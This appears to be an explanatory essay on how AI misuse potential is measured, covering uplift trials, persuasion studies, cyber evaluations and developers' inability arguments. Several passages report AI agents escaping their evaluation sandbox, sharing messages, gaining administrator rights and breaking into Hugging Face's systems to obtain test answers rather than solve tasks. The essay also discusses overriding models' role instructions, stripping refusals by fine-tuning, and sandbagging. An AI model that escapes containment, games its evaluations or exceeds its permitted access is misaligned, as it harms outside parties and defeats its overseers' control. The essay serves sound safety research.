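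For Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the same comparison gives uplift ratios of 2.53 and 1.70, with descriptive statistics only. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons and contributed to its decision to apply stricter protections to Opus 4. Without an uncertainty range, a ratio of 2.53 from a small trial shows little about how much a larger group would gain. The ratio may still justify precaution, since a developer may have to release the model before it has a precise estimate.

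### A trial in a physical laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest and longest trial of its kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without human guidance in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, which used harmless materials to model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus.

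The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet, but not AI tools, which were blocked. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before the assignment, and the assessors did not know who was in which group.

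Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with models (5.2%) and five with the internet alone (6.6%). The table gives the uplift for each task, with 95% intervals:

| Task | Difference in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
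| Producing a virus | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Whole core sequence | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The cell-growing task came closest, with success rates of 68.8% for people using models and 55.3% for those without. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference on that task was significant (79.7% against 62.5%), but Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks.

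The models seem to have helped people get further even when those people did not finish a task. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. That group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

Because so few people finished, the researchers decided after the trial to pool the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was an 85.5% probability that it helped at all. The pooled estimate is more precise only because the analysis assumes that AI assistance has similar effects on different tasks.

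The models did not help more partly because they made mistakes. When participants had to assemble DNA, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with models ordered materials sooner, but were no quicker to order the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, they concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge, the kind people gain from practice, was not the only barrier.

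This explanation affects how long the result will hold. Wrong advice was an obstacle as well as poor manual skill, so the same novices could do better with a model that makes fewer mistakes. If poor manual skill had been the only obstacle, a more accurate model might not have changed much.

### Why "no significant difference" is not a bound

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core sequence, which would have given the trial a 90% chance of a significant result. Only 6.6% of the internet group completed the sequence, so the trial had much less power. They calculate a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 (a rise from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3 (a rise to about 17%).

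Five people in the internet group finished, and 13 in the group with models would have had to finish for the difference to be significant. If ten had finished, twice as many as in the internet group, the researchers would still have reported no significant difference.

As in Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's tests, a bound requires a threshold set in advance, and the whole interval has to lie below it. If the threshold is a doubling, this trial does not rule it out, because the interval for the core sequence reaches 2.62. By a rough calculation, even if the models made no difference, a trial with the same success rate would need about 370 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling, nearly five times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

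The trial gives a more useful limit on how often people with access to models succeed. Four completions out of 77 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 13% for similar novices attempting these tasks with those models in 156 hours. This is an upper bound for those conditions, although it is too high to be very reassuring.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) shows how a developer can misinterpret an uplift trial. In a small trial, novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a virus that could serve as a weapon, using either the developer's Beam model or an existing model, Kimi K3. The developer acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant and that one participant was a significant outlier, but still concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift.

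A comparison of two models can show which one helps more, but similar scores could also mean that both help a great deal compared with the internet. A small sample and an outlier make the uplift uncertain, but they do not make zero the best estimate.

### Persuasion, where researchers can measure the outcome directly

Researchers can let a model try to change people's minds, though they cannot let volunteers build a weapon to see whether a model helps. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, mainly from the University of Oxford and AISI, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again.

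| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The 14.7 pence difference is fairly precise, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence. The ratio is much less certain, because the canvassers' effect could have been as small as 1.5 pence.

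This is not quite uplift, because the AI replaced the human persuader instead of assisting one. But a campaigner with the same model could let it hold the conversation, so the AI's result is a lower bound on what that campaigner could achieve by text with similar people. Most estimates in the table have intervals that extend only about 1.5 points on either side. Because the conversations were cheap and harmless, Hackenburg and colleagues could collect around 1,000 of them for each type of human persuader, a number that an eight-week laboratory trial cannot match.

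Even this result depended on the set-up. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of roughly human length, sent at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits, and the number of claims strongly predicted how far people's views moved, whether or not the claims were accurate.

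Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. When participants made a new donation decision after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on it. Participants were also paid to take part in conversations that many people would ignore, so the results do not show how much effect a real campaign would have.

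### How trial participants differ from attackers

The participants in Hong and colleagues' trial were mostly undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the protocol. The rules barred them from studying the tasks at home or asking anyone for help. Someone planning an attack could do both and might be more determined, but could also be less able or lack access to a laboratory. These differences could make the trial's estimate too high or too low.

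Other kinds of attacker would need their own trials. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can combine that help with their members' skills and equipment. States may gain less in relative terms because they are already so capable, but a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms.

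Four hours is also very little training in using models. Over the eight weeks, individual use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, and 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image for analysis. People who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells, which suggests that more use alone was not enough but does not show what skilled use could achieve. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices who had access to them, so those novices could have improved their scores by relying on the models more. A trial with unskilled users therefore has its own elicitation gap.

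The stand-in tasks were easier than a real project in some respects, because Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, simplified the DNA assembly and let people work on the steps separately. A person who completed all the tasks would still have been far from making a weapon. How these simplifications affected the measured uplift is harder to judge, because models may help most with planning and finding suppliers, which the trial left out.

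The models may also have given more help than the public versions would have, because their safety classifiers were switched off. The difference may be small, since 89.6% of the participants who had access to models in Zhang and colleagues' study gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards.

The trial ended in August 2025, and participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had already published the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be an appropriate estimate of the worst case. A developer who cites the trial in support of a newer model has to argue separately that the newer model would not help novices more than the tested models did.

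### Obstacles that benchmarks leave out

Supporters of such trials can reply that benchmarks are worse guides because they leave out the practical work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, while experts without models scored 22%. Hong and colleagues' results make it very unlikely that novices with mid-2025 models would work like experts in a laboratory, as someone who saw only those scores might expect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests and laboratories, so the gap between the two studies does not measure how wrong that expectation would be.

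Forecasts provide a fairer comparison because they concerned the same trial. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core sequence, a difference of 15 percentage points. The interval for the actual difference ends at 6.9 points, so the trial gives good evidence against a gain as large as they expected. It does not rule out the ratio they expected between the groups' completion rates, which was 2.25, because the interval for that ratio reaches 2.62. Their main error may have been overestimating how many novices would succeed in either group.

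Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* explains why success could remain rare even with good advice. If a plan has seven steps that each work half the time, the whole plan works less than 1% of the time. A model that made one step certain would only double that figure. But gains on every step multiply, as in Wang and colleagues' multi-step problems. If a model raised the chance of success on every step by a factor of 1.42, Hong and colleagues' estimate, each step would work 71% of the time and the whole plan about 9% of the time. Their trial did not show an equal gain on every step, and the pooled estimate for its whole core sequence was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

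Trials can also show that a practical obstacle is weaker than people assume. Beginners usually learn to grow cells from an experienced colleague, because the work depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 55% of the people with only the internet grew cells without a teacher, so a safety argument that relied on this obstacle would have been weak even without AI.

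## Observation after release: abilities nobody had tested for

After release, far more people use a model than any tester could recruit, and they bring purposes and methods that the testers did not think of. Some of them find abilities that earlier tests missed. A well-documented case shows whether the tests had left out a task, a way of eliciting the ability, or a kind of user. Developers themselves found some of the most useful cases in their own software, in one case while testing for something else.

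### Two findings from 2022

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, used a program called MegaSyn to propose molecules that might become drugs. The program scored each molecule and penalised toxicity. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company how people might misuse such software, which its scientists had never considered. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the scientists then changed the program to reward toxicity instead.

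Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that a company's drug discovery program ran for less than six hours on a 2015 Mac and proposed 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons. Fabio Urbina, one of the scientists, said the work was no different from what the company had done before. The company therefore already had the program, the computer and the skills, but had not tested the program on this task.

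MegaSyn shows that even a product with one function can have uses that its tests miss. A disease detector returns one number about the scan it receives, whereas MegaSyn searches for whatever scores well under its scoring rule, so anyone who can edit the rule can redirect the search. Anyone describing the limits of this kind of software has to say whether users can change the rule.

The result was a list of predictions, and nobody made any of the molecules. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past weapons programmes, what seemed possible in theory was often impossible in practice. Many designs fail once someone builds them. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives an example from August 2026, in which researchers used language models trained on genomes to design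 viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of several thousand designs, and 16 worked, even with expert researchers and a full laboratory. Still, MegaSyn's list included known weapons, which suggests that at least some of its proposals were sound.

Also in 2022, Kojima and colleagues showed that language models solve many more reasoning problems if the prompt includes one extra sentence asking them to think step by step. The models' weights did not change, and benchmarks already contained problems of this type, so earlier tests had missed the ability because of how they prompted the models. Giving models even more computation for reasoning did not help much at first, as Goemans and colleagues note, but reinforcement learning later made it more effective.

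### Medical advice from models told not to give it

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software that supports clinical decisions as a medical device if it meets certain criteria. These include giving a specific directive about diagnosis or treatment instead of general information, and giving advice in an emergency when a doctor has no time to review the reasons for it. In 2024, the FDA had not authorised any language model to support clinical decisions. Gary Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania said in an interview with Penn LDI, the university's health policy institute, that most models carry disclaimers against using them to guide clinical decisions, but people do so anyway.

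In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested whether instructions could keep a model within a permitted role. They told GPT-4 and Llama-3 that they were decision-support tools in a doctor's office, were not authorised as devices, and must not give specific treatment directives, especially in emergencies. They then asked each model for advice on preventive care, next on an emergency such as sepsis or cardiac arrest, and finally sent it a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. They ran this sequence five times in each of five clinical settings, which gave 25 responses per model for each type of request.

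| Request | GPT-4 responses outside the permitted role | Llama-3 responses outside the permitted role |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from the intern | 80% | 36% |

The researchers had meant the intern's plea as a trick to get past the instructions, but both models broke the rules more often when asked directly. The zero for Llama-3 on preventive care leaves out device-like advice that appeared on the screen before a refusal quickly replaced it. This happened in one of its five family medicine responses and three of its five psychiatry responses, probably because a filter caught the text after the model had written it.

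*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) is the final version of the study, published in a medical journal. Weissman said in an interview that the models gave device-like advice even when the prompt included one or more examples of permitted answers.

Outside researchers ran this study on models already on the market, and Llama-3 had been public for only a few months. The study measured a propensity, and showed that describing an intended use to a model does not confine the model to that use. It did not uncover an unknown capability, since anyone could already see that these models answered medical questions. The sample was small, because five repeats of the same scenario are not five independent cases, and both models are now old. But a few failures are enough to show that an instruction is not a reliable limit.

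Responses outside the permitted role could also be poor. Weissman and colleagues judged all of the advice clinically appropriate, yet their table of selected recommendations lists aspirin as Llama-3's advice for both anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) and opioid overdose. Aspirin treats neither condition. The study is therefore better evidence of what the models would attempt than of how well they would do it.

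The FDA normally authorises a device for a specific medical purpose. This approach works best if the device does little else. Weissman and colleagues suggest either finding stronger ways to constrain a model's output or creating a new kind of authorisation for general decision support. Weissman thinks the second option might be easier, but adds that nobody yet knows how to ensure safety and effectiveness across so many uses.

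### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first gave it only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, because of its skill at attacking software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to attack software. They attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing software.

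The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws it found in the Firefox browser into working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw, only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. In another test, Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Opus 4.6 never took complete control of a program's execution, while Mythos Preview did so on ten fully patched targets.

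Anthropic's own researchers had found all this by the day of the announcement. This is a case of pre-release testing that worked, because the company already had cyberattacks on its list of dangers to test for. But if a skill can arise without anyone training for it, a developer cannot rely on a list of training goals to decide what to test, and it would have no test for a skill missing from both that list and its list of dangers.

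The statement about training is Anthropic's own account, and a model "not explicitly" trained for an ability could still have been trained on a good deal of relevant material. CSIS points out that developers train models heavily on code and favour skills whose results are easy to check, and exploits are among the easiest to check. The ability may therefore have been closer to the training goals than Anthropic's wording suggests.

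The case also shows how quickly a correct statement about one model can mislead people about the next. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, which was consistent with its tests. A software company that had assumed this was true of Anthropic's models in general would have been wrong within weeks.

Some of the model's abilities had precedents in older systems. Google's Big Sleep found a previously unknown flaw in 2024, and Goemans and colleagues cite several outside teams that in 2024 and 2025 built systems based on language models to detect vulnerabilities. The larger change seems to have been in developing exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned that Mythos Preview could both turn flaws into the components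 of an attack and combine those components into a complete attack.

Opus 4.6 might have succeeded more than twice with a better scaffold. Rerunning older models with current scaffolds would show how much of the difference came from the new model. AISI independently tested Mythos Preview and found it was a step up from earlier models, whose cyber performance had already been improving rapidly.

Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked the model to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. A bound that assumed such people would fail would have been wrong. But this was not a trial, and nobody can calculate a success rate for novices without knowing how many engineers tried and how many failed.

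### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol. One of the tests, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find a vulnerability and write a working exploit for it. OpenAI ran the test in isolated environments, without the filters it uses in its products, so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability.

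Some agents looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), they reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the internal server that supplied their software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, might have the answers. They then used login details they found exposed online and further flaws in the company's systems to run code on 41 of its production server workers and download four private code repositories.

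The behaviour had started two months earlier, during training:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tries to break through the package server to reach the internet, and fails |
| 12–13 May | Agents leave notes for one another on the server, which becomes a message board |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in the server |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run obtain administrator rights on the server |
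| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff decide that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The server fails under the agents' activity, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents build a new message board out of the names of folders |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it |

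The incident was a failure of containment. OpenAI had given many separate runs the same login details for the package server, which let the agents exchange messages without breaking into anything. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs. Better isolation could have prevented the harm to Hugging Face without any change to the models.

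The incident also revealed a propensity that OpenAI had not measured. ExploitGym tested whether agents could write exploits, but OpenAI had no test of how often they would attack the infrastructure around them to get a better score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The security news site CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security.

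OpenAI built a test of this propensity only after the incident. It found that the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This still leaves a problem at scale. If the rate were 5% in the research environment, a hundredfold reduction would leave about five cases in 10,000 runs. The result also shows that a propensity measured in one environment may not hold in another.

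It is harder to decide whether the incident revealed a new capability. OpenAI was already testing for skill at finding and exploiting flaws, so its tests had not missed that ability. But ExploitGym was supposed to measure what an agent could do on its own task, and these agents pooled their discoveries. One of them found 14 sets of Hugging Face login details and posted them on the message board, where agents in later runs could find them. Agents that share discoveries this way can get further as a group than any of them could alone, and a test that scores each run separately does not measure how far the group can get. Goemans and colleagues had warned in June that many interacting AI systems could have a "collective capability" that tests of a single model would not predict.

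The message board also makes the scores less reliable, because runs that exchange login details and working attacks are not independent trials. An agent that copied a solution would have received credit for a skill it had not used. The scores could therefore overstate how well the models solved the assigned tasks and understate what they could do as a group.

On this evidence, the incident was a containment failure that exposed an unmeasured propensity in the agents and, to a lesser extent, an unmeasured ability to work together. CSIS calls it an early example of dangerous capabilities and loss of control reinforcing each other. Even an accurate ExploitGym score could not have shown the limits of what the agents would do, because it measured only one of the relevant factors.

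OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That is hard to reconcile with its own timeline, in which agents got around their restrictions in several separate runs over about ten weeks. On 19 July, agents based on a different unreleased model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left on the server. However, the runs were not independent, because they shared a server and OpenAI had trained the main research model during the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet access existed. That training may have strengthened the behaviour, so other companies' models might behave this way less often.

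Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis that focused on how the agents collaborated. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events from 7 to 13 July. Their analysis is therefore an outside check on the attack, but not on the warning signs in May and June.

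### From cases to a rate

These cases show that tests can miss important abilities and tendencies, but not how often they do. Estimating that rate requires knowing how many searches for untested abilities found nothing. Suppose 300 teams each search a released model for something it supposedly cannot do, and six succeed. If only those six publish, a reader sees six successes in six reports, even though only 2% of the searches succeeded.

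Even an honest report of one success can make it look easier than it was. The run in which Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this number makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. The whole search, which also turned up several dozen other findings, took about 1,000 runs and cost just under $20,000, a better guide to what a similar attack would cost.

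Other successes never become public. A criminal who finds a dangerous use has good reason to keep it secret, and a developer may have to withhold details. When Carlini and colleagues published their results, fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities had been fully patched, so outsiders could check very few of the claims. In the autumn of 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Goemans and colleagues, citing Anthropic, give this as an example of how bad actors could misuse a model by building it into a larger system. Such accounts leave out groups that no developer catches. Published cases could therefore exaggerate or understate the true rate.

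Even careful testers can miss an ability that is discovered later. Suppose a model scores 20% on a dangerous task at its release in January, and 60% in November. If the improvement came from a prompt that was already public in January, the testers missed something they could have found. If it came from a scaffold that someone invented in October, they may have used the best procedure available to them. The difference matters for judging the testers, but in both cases 20% was too low a ceiling for anyone who relied on it until the end of the year.

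Researchers could run old models twice, first with only the methods that existed when the models came out and then with current methods. The first run would show what the original tests missed, and the difference between the two results would show what later methods added.

The cases here do not come from a systematic count, so they cannot show how often developers are wrong about what their models cannot do. A study to estimate that rate would start with a fixed list of released models and what their developers claimed the models could not do. Independent teams would then put the same amount of effort into disproving each claim and publish every result, including the failures. If they examined one claim for each of 40 models and disproved four, the estimated rate would be 10%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 24%. This estimate would be rough and would hold only for the amount of effort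 the teams had made.

Routine records could help as well. CSIS recommends that government agencies buying advanced models require repeated evaluations, incident reports and audit logs. Incident reports would add to the known successes, while logs could show how many people had tried something similar and failed. Both work best for models that a company runs on its own servers. When people download a model's weights and run it on their own computers, the developer has no logs to examine.

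## Documents that claim to bound misuse potential

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before the public can search it for untested abilities. Developers explain these decisions in system cards, model cards and research papers, and many of the explanations rest on an inability argument, which is the argument that a model is safe to release because it cannot do the harmful thing. Barnett and Thiergart objected that failed tests cannot prove inability, but they conceded that evaluators who outperform the likely attackers could bound what those attackers would achieve. To use that concession, a developer has to defend five claims:

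| Claim | What would break it |
|---|---|
| The developer has listed the serious ways to misuse the model | Someone finds a harmful use that is not on the list |
| The proxy tasks are no harder than the real ones | The model fails a proxy task for a reason that would not stop an attacker |
| The testers' elicitation is at least as good as the attackers' | An attacker has a better scaffold, better training data or more time |
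| The scores stay below the level at which the model would be dangerous | The developer set that level too high, or ran too few trials to tell |
| The safety margin covers later gains | A new method adds more than the margin |

To show that a model can't carry out an attack, evaluators need proxy tasks that are easier than the attack, even though people often complain that benchmarks are easier than real work. A model that fails a simple version of an attack will probably fail the real one. Failing a harder or merely different task is weaker evidence, because the model may still be useful to an attacker.

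All five claims have to be true. If each had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all were true would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. To be 95% confident in the whole argument, a developer would need about 99% confidence in each claim. If one claim is false, the model may still be harmless, but the tests would no longer be good evidence that it is.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes practices common among the forum's member AI companies. Some assessments compare a new model with an older one. Others test for a "bottleneck", a skill that experts think attackers lack, or simulate much of an attack from start to finish. The forum warns that experts can pick the wrong bottleneck. If they decide that the hard part of making a new biological weapon is coming up with the idea, a model that is bad at generating ideas could pass the assessment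 and still help with the laboratory work.

The forum advises developers to match the elicitation that relevant adversaries could realistically achieve, given their resources and alternatives. It also suggests leaving room for better techniques or treating the results as valid for a limited time. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary text from July 2025, similarly commit to matching the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, and to keeping a safety margin for under-elicitation and later gains.

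More than 100 researchers, officials and company staff met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They concluded that current tests are still not enough to rule out a given harmful capability, and that established methods cannot give high-confidence assurances about a model's worst-case risks. If they are right, a developer who follows all of this guidance can still make only a partial case that its model's potential for misuse is limited.

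### Standing in for attackers and for the model

Redwood Research distinguishes two uses of elicitation in an inability argument. One is to estimate what human attackers could achieve with the model. A team of testers prompts the model, gives it tools or fine-tunes it, and the developer treats the team's best result as an upper limit on what attackers would achieve. To judge whether that limit holds, the developer compares the testers' labour and skills with the attackers'. In Redwood Research's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might use the model, and each contractor is probably more skilled.

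The testers' other job is to stand in for the model itself, which may behave differently once people are using it. The model might be sandbagging during the test. It might also keep an aversion to harmful tasks after its developer has trained it to comply, or imitate what a human would do when it has a better method of its own. Testers therefore try to build a version of the model at least as dangerous as the real one could turn out to be. Comparing the testers' skill with that of attackers does not rule out these problems, because even a skilled team could be testing a model that is not showing its full capabilities.

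Fine-tuning removes this kind of underperformance only if the model also underperforms during training. Suppose testers collect ten dangerous tasks, train on five chosen at random and test on the rest. One of the ten is colluding with other AI systems, and the model holds back only on that one. Collusion has an even chance of being among the test tasks. If it is, the training doesn't correct the underperformance, and a low score is weak evidence that the model can't collude. Training on human demonstrations can also give misleading results. Redwood Research notes that AI agents in one set of research tasks checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training an agent to copy the experts might make it worse.

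Redwood Research assumes throughout that the model and its environment stay fixed. A team hired to stand in for today's lone attackers cannot also stand in for every researcher who might publish a better scaffold or training method in the next few years. The developer can instead forecast those improvements, or repeat the tests at intervals and treat conditions as fixed in between. If a later test gives a worrying result, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but only while the weights stay on its servers. It cannot take back published weights, so the original bound has to remain valid as methods improve.

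### Fine-tuning a model for the worst case

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained it to be as dangerous as they could make it, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed an attacker with expertise in machine learning, relevant training data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

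They first removed the refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology and hacking.

For biology, OpenAI gave gpt-oss a web browser and a mixture of public and private datasets. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest below human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so to improve this skill, OpenAI had another of its models, o3, insert errors into real protocols for gpt-oss to find. For hacking, OpenAI used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

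The main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had judged below the "High" threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge and did worse on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average. It scored below the 54% expert baseline for finding errors in protocols.

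One biology test shows why the fine-tuning was necessary. The released model scored zero on long written questions about creating biological threats because it always refused, so its score did not measure its ability to answer them. The fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

In hacking, the extra training made little difference. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. No model, including o3, solved any of the five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues expected a security professional to solve all five, so they took failure as a strong sign that a model lacks skills it would need for a real attack.

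However, many of the failures came from misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and giving up on promising approaches. A better scaffold might fix some of these, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple. They tried several other elicitation methods, none of which added more than four percentage points. They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. The limit these scores imply therefore depends on the attacker. Someone privately searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to break into a live network unnoticed probably could not.

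METR (2025) reviewed the methods for OpenAI and made 17 recommendations, all of which had to be feasible within 14 working days. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR considered six of the 17 urgent and judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six. METR was still concerned about the threshold, because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline in all but one of the four biology tests. Much therefore depended on the remaining test, ProtocolQA, which measures the ability to find errors in protocols.

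OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High in advance, but did not share them or the reasons for them. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the published scores fall below the thresholds. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, though it says the approval process did not change its conclusions.

OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. An attacker with very little money could download them and build on the start-up's work. An elicitation budget for an open-weight model therefore has to include work that other people may do and give away.

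### Absolute and relative claims

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two questions about the release, one of which is whether adversaries could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the experiments and concluded that even robust fine-tuning had not brought the model to that level. This is an absolute claim because it compares the model with a fixed level of danger.

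OpenAI's other question was whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It found that on most tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well. This is a relative claim, so it could be true even if gpt-oss were dangerous, as long as equally dangerous models were already available.

Relative claims have the advantage that they need no agreed danger threshold, and a flaw in a test may affect both models being compared alike. Wallace and colleagues also made their comparison cautious by fine-tuning gpt-oss but not its rivals, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They therefore probably understated what attackers could already do with those models and overstated what gpt-oss would add.

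But a comparison with a model judged safe depends on that judgement being right. If o3 was more dangerous than OpenAI thought, a score below o3's is less reassuring. Two models with equal capability can also have different misuse potential because of how they are released. People used o3 through OpenAI's servers, where the company could watch for misuse and close accounts. It can do neither for a downloaded copy of gpt-oss.

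Small advances can also add up. Suppose the best open model scores 30% on a dangerous task, and experts score 54%. If each new release beats the previous best by three points, every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, yet the ninth release will score 57%, more than the experts. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers of open-weight models to consider absolute risk as well.

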